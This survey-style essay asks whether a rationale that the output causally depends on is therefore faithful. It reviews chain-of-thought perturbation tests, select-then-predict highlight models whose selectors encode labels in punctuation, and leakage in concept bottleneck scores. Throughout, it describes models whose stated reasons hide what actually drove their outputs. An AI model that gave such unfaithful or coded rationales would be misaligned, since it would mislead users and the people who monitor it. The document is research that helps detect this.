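# Is causal use in the forward pass enough to make an explanation faithful?

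## The claim, and how causal use is tested

Many AI systems show a rationale with their output. A rationale is whatever a system produces and shows as the grounds for its output. A program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable may highlight the words it relied on. An image classifier may list the concepts it detected in a photograph, each with a score, or display stored examples, called prototypes, that parts of the photograph resemble. A language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It may also leave a record of its tool calls, which are the searches and calculations it ran in other software.

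*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods for explaining NLP models, distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has made its prediction, from built-in explanations, which the model itself produces. Some systems with built-in explanations produce a rationale first and then compute the answer from it, and researchers often call the rationale faithful for that reason. This assumes what may be called the causal-use criterion, that a rationale is faithful if the model's computation of its output depends on it. Dependence here means that changing the rationale while holding the input fixed changes the output.

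The criterion is attractive because it rules out every explanation composed after the answer. Such an explanation can contain anything, since changing it could not have changed the answer. Testing for causal use also often requires no view of the model's internals. Explicit versions of the criterion are common. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful thinking process to be procedurally correct and the prediction to change when someone alters the justification. Under one yes-or-no measure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a chain of thought counts as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the prediction. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) trace a line of work that defines faithfulness as causal dependence, though they reject the definition.

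Much research assumes that chains of thought are faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 217 had central claims that depended on the chain being an account of the model's computation.

### Faithful, plausible, and faithful by construction

The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where a faithful interpretation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A complete copy of the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, would be a perfectly faithful explanation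 but would convince nobody. If readers were instead asked how they would have decided, and then given their own answer as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because people may trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. This is largely why the field turned to experiments on the model.

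The definition leaves a lot open, including what a model's "reasoning process" is. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation that has to be specified further for each use. Some definitions are stricter than causal use, and some of these also require the explanation to be complete. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no question with the question of how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

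The phrase "faithful by construction" refers to a narrower idea. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) build a text classifier in separate parts. One model scores the words of a document for importance, an extractor uses those scores to select a short snippet, and a second model classifies the document from the snippet alone. However complicated the second model is, it can use only those words, so the snippet can be given to the user as the explanation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the snippet is faithful only with respect to the second model, and that the scores used to select it need not be faithful to anything. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

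### Two paths from input to output

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. In some systems the rationale is a layer inside a single pass. For example, the early layers of a bird classifier might compute scores for "red wing" and "hooked beak", and the later layers would compute the species from those scores. The scores can also measure similarity to prototypes.

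A language model instead makes one forward pass for each token (a word or a piece of one), adds the token to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Its chain of thought is therefore an output of earlier passes and an input to later ones. Tool-call results are also inputs to later passes, but other software writes them. In both kinds of system, the rationale can be an intermediate step in computing the answer. An experimenter can edit text by typing, but needs access to the network's internals to change a layer.

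The possible arrangements can be drawn as a diagram with arrows between the input, the rationale and the output. In the mediated path, one arrow runs from the input to the rationale and another from the rationale to the output, so the input affects the output through the rationale. A third arrow, the direct path, may run straight from the input to the output. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the post-hoc case as one where the output produces the rationale, or the input produces both, and no arrow runs from the rationale to the output.

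In the classifier of Jain and colleagues, the input has no direct path to the answer because the second model never receives the rest of the document. A chain of thought leaves a direct path open, since the question stays in the text and the model can read it on every later pass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this shortcut as the mark of unfaithful reasoning. Its example is a misleading hint in the question that changes the answer while the chain stays nearly the same. A model can also use both paths. In the experiments of *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the same internal features had similar effects on the answer with and without a chain of thought. Causal theory has formulas for dividing an effect between the two paths.

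### Editing the rationale

To find out whether a rationale affects the output, an experimenter intervenes, changing one part of the system on purpose to see what else changes. The experimenter can delete the rationale, cut it short, corrupt it or replace it with another. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, set the pattern for these experiments on language models, and later papers still use its tests. It mainly studied an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing chains of thought that averaged four sentences.

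For the first test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing well before the end, the remaining sentences look post-hoc. For the second test, they inserted a mistake into the chain and let the model continue from there. One question concerns an invented people, the Huhulians, of whom 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, one of the answer options. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so in this instance the model followed the altered chain over the question.

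The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On two sets of school science questions and a third set at a similar level, it did so less than 10% of the time. The test that inserted mistakes into the chain ranked the tasks in almost the same order. How much the answers depended on the chain did not closely match how much the chain improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

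Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to check for different failures. They replaced the chain with rows of dots to see whether the benefit came merely from the computation that extra tokens allow, and accuracy did not rise. They also had a model reword the chain, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy hardly changed. A changed answer here would have counted against faithfulness. Each test can rule out one way of being unfaithful, but Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that passing does not establish faithfulness, since they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning to compare the chain with.

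On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions unaided. If so, a dependence score partly measures how hard the task is for the model, which is different from whether the text describes the model accurately.

Newer models show the same unevenness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models' answers before and after the chain of thought on commonsense, analytical and science questions. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary assistant models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

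Dependence also varies within a single chain. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at chains that the model needed, and found that confidence in the final answer usually jumps at one sentence, often near the middle. They then altered a fifth of the numbers in chains that the open model gpt-oss-20b had written for competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after that sentence, and in 61% when they came in or before it. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because in the early condition they also removed the later text, including any correct figures the model might have used instead. Still, much of the later text was rechecking that had little or no effect on the answer.

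### What a positive or a negative result shows

A positive result shows that something in the rationale affects the output, but not which part. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that the worked solutions in common mathematics benchmarks end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of such solutions lowered a small open model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the last line. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. A 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%, so this failure may well be confined to small models, but the test has the same limitation at any size.

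Training can improve a model by the causal-use criterion while making its reasoning less informative. *CRoS* (2026) rewarded models during training when shortening their chains of thought changed the answer. The chains shrank to 350 tokens or fewer, compared with an average of about 1,900 under a reward for correct answers alone. The share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41% under one version of the reward and 31% under another. The proposed explanation is that an uninformative chain leaves the model closer to guessing, and a guess changes easily.

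A negative result is no easier to interpret. The rationale may have mattered even when editing it changes nothing, because the model may have had more than one route to the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two forms of this problem, both familiar from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, two causes act together and either would have been enough, so removing one leaves the effect in place. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Neural networks routinely compensate for missing parts. When an experimenter deletes a component, later components often adjust and part of the behaviour survives, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls self-repair. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a bound for reasoning text. If a model has *k* independent lines of reasoning,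 each sufficient for the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, and the chain will look decorative even though the model reasons through it.

Better controls would address some of this. Garcia recommends first asking the question with no chain at all, because if the model does just as well that way, we learn little about how it uses a chain when corrupting one leaves its answer unchanged. It also helps to distinguish, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does, whether a model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain constrains what comes after, since a model that could have managed without the chain may still follow a false step. An edit may also produce text so unlike the training data that the answer changes merely because the text is strange, a worry that Lyu and colleagues raise about deletion tests in general.

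Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested faithfulness measures on cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs, for instance that the capital of France is Berlin and that it is London. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each explanation is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. All seven measures, including the four from Lanham and colleagues, often did no better than chance at preferring the faithful explanation. The explanations were mostly synthetic, which makes the comparison clean, but they differ somewhat from the chains that models write themselves.

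### A loan refused for its postcode

Better tests would not remove the deeper difficulty, as an invented example shows. A lender uses a model with two stages. The first stage reads the application and writes either "income too low" or "income sufficient". The second stage reads only that statement and refuses or approves the loan accordingly. Nobody knows that the first stage ignores income and writes "income too low" whenever the applicant's postcode is on a certain list, and "income sufficient" otherwise.

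| What the experimenter does | Sentence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (income 20,000, postcode on the list) | income too low | refuse |
| Replaces the sentence by hand | income sufficient | approve |
| Raises the income to 90,000 | income too low | refuse |
| Changes the postcode to one off the list | income sufficient | approve |

The second row is a perfect positive result. The decision depends wholly on the sentence, with no direct path from the input to the decision, so the sentence is faithful by construction in the sense of Jain and colleagues. The third and fourth rows show that the postcode drives the decision. It is an unreported driver, meaning a feature of the input that changes the output but that the rationale omits.

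A defender of the criterion can reply that the sentence accurately describes why the second stage refused: it read "income too low". But the applicant wanted to know why the lender refused, and the lender's model includes the first stage. The sentence would still pass if the criterion were applied to both stages at once, because the output of the whole system depends on it. Yet an ordinary reader will take "income too low" to mean that the model assessed the income and that a higher one could have led to approval, and both are false. Editing the sentence cannot reveal this, because setting the rationale by hand removes the input's influence on it. The test can then detect only the rationale's influence on the output.

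The example has some basis in practice. Shanklin and colleagues describe the American rule that a creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, which have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a closely similar hypothetical case, in which the first stage of a review classifier reacts to the word "Iran" and passes on only the word "disappointed".

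Four questions come out of the loan case, and they apply to any system that computes its answer from a rationale.

1. Does the output depend on the rationale? This is the causal-use criterion itself. For the loan model the answer is yes, and replacing the sentence is enough to show it.
2. Does it depend on the stated content, that is, on what a competent human reader takes the rationale to say? The second stage might respond to the meaning of "income too low", or only to that exact string of letters. Rewording the sentence as "earnings insufficient" would help to tell which.
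3. Does anything bypass the rationale? Here nothing does. If the second stage also received the postcode, it could refuse an applicant whatever the sentence said.
4. What determined the rationale? The postcode did. To discover this the experimenter has to leave the sentence alone, vary the application, and watch what the first stage writes.

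## Text highlights that are the classifier's only input

Text classifiers with the same two-stage design as the hypothetical loan model have existed for about a decade. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built one that predicts star ratings from beer reviews (*Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, 2016). Its rationale is a highlight, which is a few words selected from the review.

1. A selector reads the whole review, gives each word a probability of being highlighted, and draws a selection from those probabilities.
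2. A predictor receives only the highlighted words and outputs a rating.
3. During training, the error in the rating adjusts both parts together.

For a review that gave a beer's look five stars, the highlight should be something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody shows the selector which words to pick. Training simply lowers the average of this cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words highlighted) + λ₂ × (places where highlighting starts or stops)

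The first term favours words that are enough to predict the rating. The other two, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂, favour short, connected phrases. Lei and colleagues assume that people can interpret a short highlight, but no term in the objective refers to what the words mean. The early results were still good. Of the words highlighted for appearance, 96% came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a rival method.

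As in Jain and colleagues' classifier, the design leaves no direct path from the full text to the prediction, which guarantees causal use of the highlight. Researchers still infer faithfulness from that guarantee. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) says that predicting from the highlight alone ensures a faithful interpretation, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains a selector and predictor under one joint objective. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) say the design is attractive because it guarantees that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but the selector reads every word, and a word it leaves out can still determine which words it highlights.

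### A code made of punctuation

Because the selector reads the whole text, it can classify the text itself and use the highlight to signal its answer to the predictor. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration. In one code they describe, the selector highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones, so the predictor only needs to check which mark is highlighted. The selector would highlight the full stop in an invented film review such as "Great acting, and a clever ending." The predictor would see only that full stop and classify the review as positive.

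| What the experimenter does | Highlight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | . | favourable |
| Replaces the highlight by hand | , | unfavourable |
| Changes "Great" to "Dull" and "clever" to "feeble" | , | unfavourable |

The second row passes the causal-use test perfectly. The third row shows that the adjectives drive the output, although the predictor never receives them. The review contains both punctuation marks whether it is favourable or not, so only the selector's choice between them carries information.

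This code also scores very well on the training objective, since it is accurate and only one symbol long. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and the objective penalizes each selected feature. Then the best solution for a jointly trained pair selects at most one feature per example, so the penalty meant to make highlights readable favors codes instead.

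Trained models do produce such highlights. Liu and colleagues show a favourable beer review in which only a full stop is highlighted, though they say they picked the example for effect. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2023) shows a negative one in which only a dash is highlighted. The network in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) usually degenerated, and its selector chose the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the second class.

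A code can also consist of sensible words. When Yu and colleagues trained the model of Lei and colleagues to sort reviews of a beer's appearance into positive and negative, it tended to highlight colours. In a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it highlighted "dark-brown/black color" instead. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector was using some colour words to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. Most readers would see nothing wrong with that highlight. Yu and colleagues also think codes are less likely with the graded ratings that Lei and colleagues used, because these give the selector more feedback than a yes-or-no label.

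Yu and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a selector that classifies the full review before choosing about eight words. The predictor, which saw only those words, was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a classifier given the full text. They then trained another classifier on the remaining words, and it was right 85.8% of the time. When the highlighted words were picked at random instead, a classifier trained on the rest was right 83.1% of the time. Removing the selector's highlights therefore took away slightly less of the evidence than removing random words did, even though the highlights alone let the predictor nearly match the full-text classifier.

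Liu and colleagues propose an explanation for how codes start. They had a selector pick a tenth of each review without regard to the label, and trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The predictor also did badly on new reviews, so it had mostly memorised chance patterns in the training data. But once a predictor treats a full stop as favourable, the selector lowers the loss by highlighting full stops in favourable reviews, and joint training strengthens the pattern.

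The selector can encode a single input rather than the whole verdict. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study tables of numbers, where the selector picks columns and replaces the rest with zeros. In their example, a café's profit depends on iced drinks in warm weather and hot chocolate in cold weather. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, because the predictor can infer from the zero that the day is warm. The columns it selects are genuine evidence, but on warm days the explanation omits the temperature even though it affects the prediction. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this solution can score better on the usual training objective than always selecting the temperature. If warm and cold days are equally common, the selector can omit the temperature half the time with no loss of accuracy. In their simulations, two jointly trained methods omitted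 the corresponding column in about 49% and 42% of cases.

### What a reader takes a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe three ways these highlights fail. They call codes "Trojan explanations" because the highlight carries information in a form its readers would not expect. To look for such codes, they trained a separate classifier to recover a model's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. It was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 54% of the time for Jain and colleagues' model, whose two parts are trained separately. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses position. A selector that uses no code could produce a similar result if, say, favourable reviewers tended to put their verdict at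 the end.

Their second failure, the dominant selector, involves no code. The predictor reads the highlight in the ordinary way, but the selector chose it because of other words, as in the "Iran" review mentioned earlier. Similarly, the only word highlighted in a long, mixed review of a book holder is "nice". A customer cannot tell from this whether the product's sturdiness affected the verdict, because the selector may have used it. The third failure is lost accuracy. Lei and colleagues' model made 22% more errors on film reviews than a comparable classifier that read the full text, whereas people can point to their reasons without making worse decisions.

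Jacovi and Goldberg trace all three to a mismatch between two parts of an explanation, which they take from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution gives the chain of events that led to a decision. Social attribution assigns an intent to it, as when we explain that someone drank water because she was thirsty. People attribute intent to models too. They may read a highlight as a summary, made before any decision and containing everything that mattered, or as evidence, chosen to support a decision already made. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither. If the selector has already made a prediction, the real order is predict, select, predict, and the highlight is no longer a neutral summary. The highlight can't count as evidence for an earlier decision either, because the model is supposed to select before it predicts.

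Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose *aligned* faithfulness, which requires that the interpretation give accurate causal information about the decision and that the model behave in line with the intent its readers attribute to it. What counts as aligned depends on the task and on what the reader wants to do, such as dispute a decision or find a bug. They do not require highlights to be plausible, and they oppose doing so. Aligned faithfulness is hard to test, however, because readers differ in what they expect and, as Jacovi and Goldberg concede, there is no limit to the codes a model might use.

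### Faithful but unreadable

Someone who accepts the causal-use criterion could still say that a coded highlight is perfectly faithful and just unreadable, because the full stop determined the predictor's output and people who misunderstand it don't know the code. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves call such highlights faithful but useless, and much the same was true of the complete copy of a model's weights.

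The reply holds for the predictor, as it did for the second stage of the loan model. We can test it for the whole classifier by telling the reader what the full stop encodes. They then know that the selector classified the review as favourable, which they already knew from the output, but not that "Great" and "clever" were responsible. A skilled enough reader could work out the model's whole procedure from a copy of its weights, but no one could recover the adjectives from a full stop. The highlight's lack of reasons is therefore a bigger problem than its unreadability.

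*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the highlight is entirely readable. A hidden classifier reads the whole text and judges it positive or negative. The selector then highlights the three most positive or three most negative words to match, and the predictor, which sees only those words, gives the same verdict. The highlight looks like an excellent explanation, but it reveals no more about the hidden classifier than a coded highlight would.

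Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers both kinds of case. Let *v* be the positions that the selector picked and *a* the words found there. The highlight encodes if

P(label | the words at *v* are *a*, and the selector picked *v*) ≠ P(label | the words at *v* are *a*)

for some set of highlights that occurs with non-zero probability. In the punctuation example, suppose that half of all reviews are favourable and every one ends in a full stop. Knowing that a review ends in a full stop leaves the chance of a favourable label at 50%. Knowing that the selector picked the full stop raises it to 100%. If a highlight does not encode, all its information about the label is in the words shown, which is what most readers assume. (Concept scores can carry hidden information in a similar way.)

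Encoding is difficult to detect. Puli and colleagues prove that highlights can encode and still get top marks on two established scores for explanations. A third score, EVAL-X, was meant to catch such highlights, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that highlights built purely from a model's predicted labels can do well on it. Using their own score, Puli and colleagues found encoding in highlights that a language model had chosen for film reviews, even though it had been prompted to avoid encoding.

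### How far the remedies work

Yu and colleagues proposed adding an adversary that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the selector when the adversary succeeds, which discourages it from selecting only a full stop and leaving all the evidence in the unselected words. For their selector that classifies the text before selecting words, adding the adversary lowered accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%. For Lei and colleagues' model, accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 73.2%. Chance was about 50%, so a good deal of evidence stayed outside the highlights, though some of it probably had to because the highlights were limited to about eight words.

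Zheng and colleagues point out a way around the adversary. The selector can highlight all the relevant words, plus the first word of the text for a positive verdict or the first two for a negative one. This leaves no relevant words for the adversary to use, but the predictor can still ignore everything except the opening words. The relevant words it ignores even make the highlight look better.

Other designs give the predictor information about the full text, or have the selector and predictor share the component that reads the text, but Liu and colleagues report that these can still fail. Their method trains an attacker to find fragments of each review that make the predictor give the wrong verdict, then trains the predictor to be undecided about those fragments. The attacker's success rate fell from a very high level to around 50%. Overlap with human highlights, on a scale from 0 to 100,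 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. The drop in the attacker's success rate is better evidence of faithfulness, since overlap with human highlights mainly measures plausibility.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found no existing method that guaranteed its selections would not mislead by encoding extra information. Ellinson and colleagues come closer. They replace unselected values with random draws from the data, so the predictor cannot easily detect what the selector left out. In a typical run, their method selected the switching column every time, as did an older method that trains the predictor separately on inputs with random parts removed. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the selector keeps or drops each value whole and the replacements fit the values it kept.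 The working version meets neither condition, so its support is experimental. It also selects too much. In the switching-column tasks that used real credit-card records with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. Adapting the method to text may be harder, since a random word in a sentence is easy to spot.

Jacovi and Goldberg would change the order instead. In their predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same verdict, and a final step checks that it does. In one example, a classifier had labelled a business story about Siemens phones as science and technology. The method showed that the classifier would have been right without the headline, and that the word "Siemens" in the headline was enough by itself to change the label. This scheme removes the hidden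 verdict, but it doesn't meet the causal-use criterion, because the decision comes first and editing the highlight cannot change it. It also guarantees only that the highlighted words are enough for the verdict when the predictor reads them alone. Other words may have mattered more in the full text.

Zheng and colleagues object that such checks run the predictor on fragments, which raises the same worry about strange text as deletion tests. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly highlighted text in training. Zheng and colleagues would rather keep selection first and require that people understand the selector, though people seem far from understanding it. When they replaced one word with a near-synonym and the verdict stayed the same, the highlight still changed in roughly 30% of cases. They then showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten of a model's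 real selections and asked them to match further highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is close to chance.

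## Concept bottleneck models whose scores carry extra information

A highlight shows which words a classifier received, but not what information it used from them. Concept bottleneck models seem to solve this, because every number their classifier receives has a name. The standard version, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), has two parts.

1. An encoder turns an image into a list of scores, one for each named concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs".
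2. A classifier receives only those scores and outputs the answer.

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an ordinary image network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss term that trains each unit to match human annotations of its concept. The image can affect the answer only through these units' scores, so the design guarantees causal use.

They tried this on two tasks: grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts, and identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, but the concept models did slightly better on the X-rays. Passing everything through named concepts seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

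Scores can be hard or soft. A hard score is a plain yes or no. A soft score is a number such as 0.91, usually the encoder's probability that the concept is present. There are also three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the classifier learns from the human annotations and never sees the encoder's scores until both parts are finished. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the classifier then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

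cost = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

When the constant λ is small, the encoder can distort the concept scores if that improves the answer. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds in their joint models.

The main attraction of concept bottleneck models is that a person can correct their scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that score and the classifier will recalculate the arthritis grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten scores with radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. They also use such edits to explain predictions, for example by saying that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not scored the joint space as too narrow. They add that these edits are meaningful only if the scores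 match the true concepts.

### A wing score that reveals the species

A score can match its concept and still mislead. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, using the single concept "has wings". Both species have wings, so a classifier given only the true answer can't do better than 50%. But if the encoder outputs 0.91 for every photograph of A and 0.99 for every photograph of B, a classifier that answers B whenever the score is above 0.95 will be right every time.

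| What the experimenter does | Wing score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (photograph of A) | 0.91 | A |
| Raises the score by hand | 0.99 | B |
| Replaces the score with a definite yes | 1.00 | B |

The second row passes the causal-use test, but a reader who sees 0.91 will conclude that the model is fairly sure the bird has wings. That conclusion is true and unrelated to why the model answered A. This is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond whether its concept is present.

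Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible use of the true concepts:

leakage = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy with true concepts, 0)

For the wing model, leakage is max(100% − 50%, 0), or 50 percentage points. With hard scores, 0.91 and 0.99 both become "yes", accuracy falls to 50%, and leakage is zero. The minimum is zero because a model can fall short of the best accuracy through ordinary mistakes, which are not negative leakage.

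Joint training favours this leakage. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.91 for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln 0.91 ≈ 0.094, and a score of 0.99 gives about 0.010, so the average concept loss is 0.052. An encoder that gave every bird a score of almost 1 would avoid that loss, but the classifier would then have to guess, giving an answer loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With the leaking scores, the classifier can bring its loss close to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is greater than 0.693 / 0.052, or about 13. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same trade-off for cats and dogs, which both have fur and tails. The encoder can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

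### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the encoder is trained without any information about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69% because of leakage.

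Soft scores carry this extra information because they depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between yes and no. None of the remaining digits is a 4, but some look more like a 4 than others, and the score reflects the difference. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show this with points on a plane. The encoder in effect projects the points onto a line, and points with different answers can still land on different parts of it. In one test, where the concept was useless for predicting the answer, accuracy was 49.5% with hard scores and 85.6% with soft scores.

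Mahinpei and colleagues also made up a task with three concepts that were only partly informative. A network given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, while one given the encoder's soft scores reached 95.9%, even though the encoder identified the correct concept in only 87.0% of cases. When they squashed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy on the task fell to 89.5%. A score's usefulness therefore depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the concept. The researchers warn against concluding, for example, that tremors are a strong sign of Parkinson's disease in the data just because a model's tremor score predicts the disease well.

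The problem gets worse when the model lacks a concept that the answer depends on. In another of their tests, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent conditions held, each true half the time, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the third condition, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from the two alone is 75%. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% unless λ was large, because each of the two concept scores had come to carry information about the missing condition.

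Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same with real X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so their single score evidently carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. The errors of sequential models were much closer to those of predictions from the true concepts, so the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in sequential training may often be modest in practice.

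### What the measures miss

Leakage can also be large on ordinary images. Kalampalikis and colleagues used pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", that cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover. The true concepts allowed 60.0% accuracy, but a standard jointly trained concept model reached 91.2%, a leakage of about 31 points.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy. Their quantity is

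I(answer; predicted concepts | true concepts) = H(answer | true concepts) − H(answer | predicted and true concepts)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In the wing example, knowing that the bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty between A and B, and the soft score removes it, so leakage is one bit. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding in highlights has the same structure.

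To estimate the two uncertainties, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets. They tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, and the estimates generally rose as leakage increased. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, and the results varied with the type of classifier. The measure is better suited to comparing models than to certifying that a model has no leakage.

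A more basic limitation is that both measures are zero whenever the true concepts already determine the answer, whatever the scores contain, because no model can exceed the concepts' accuracy and no uncertainty remains to be removed. This is true of the bird data, because Koh and colleagues replaced the individual annotations with a majority vote for each species, and the resulting profiles identify every species. Yet Havasi and colleagues found that a joint model with a λ of 0.01 named the right species in 82.1% of photographs while getting all the concepts right in only 0.1%. They take this as proof of leakage. The result alone doesn't prove it, since a bird with a few wrong attributes might still be identifiable, but the model also failed when they supplied the right attributes.

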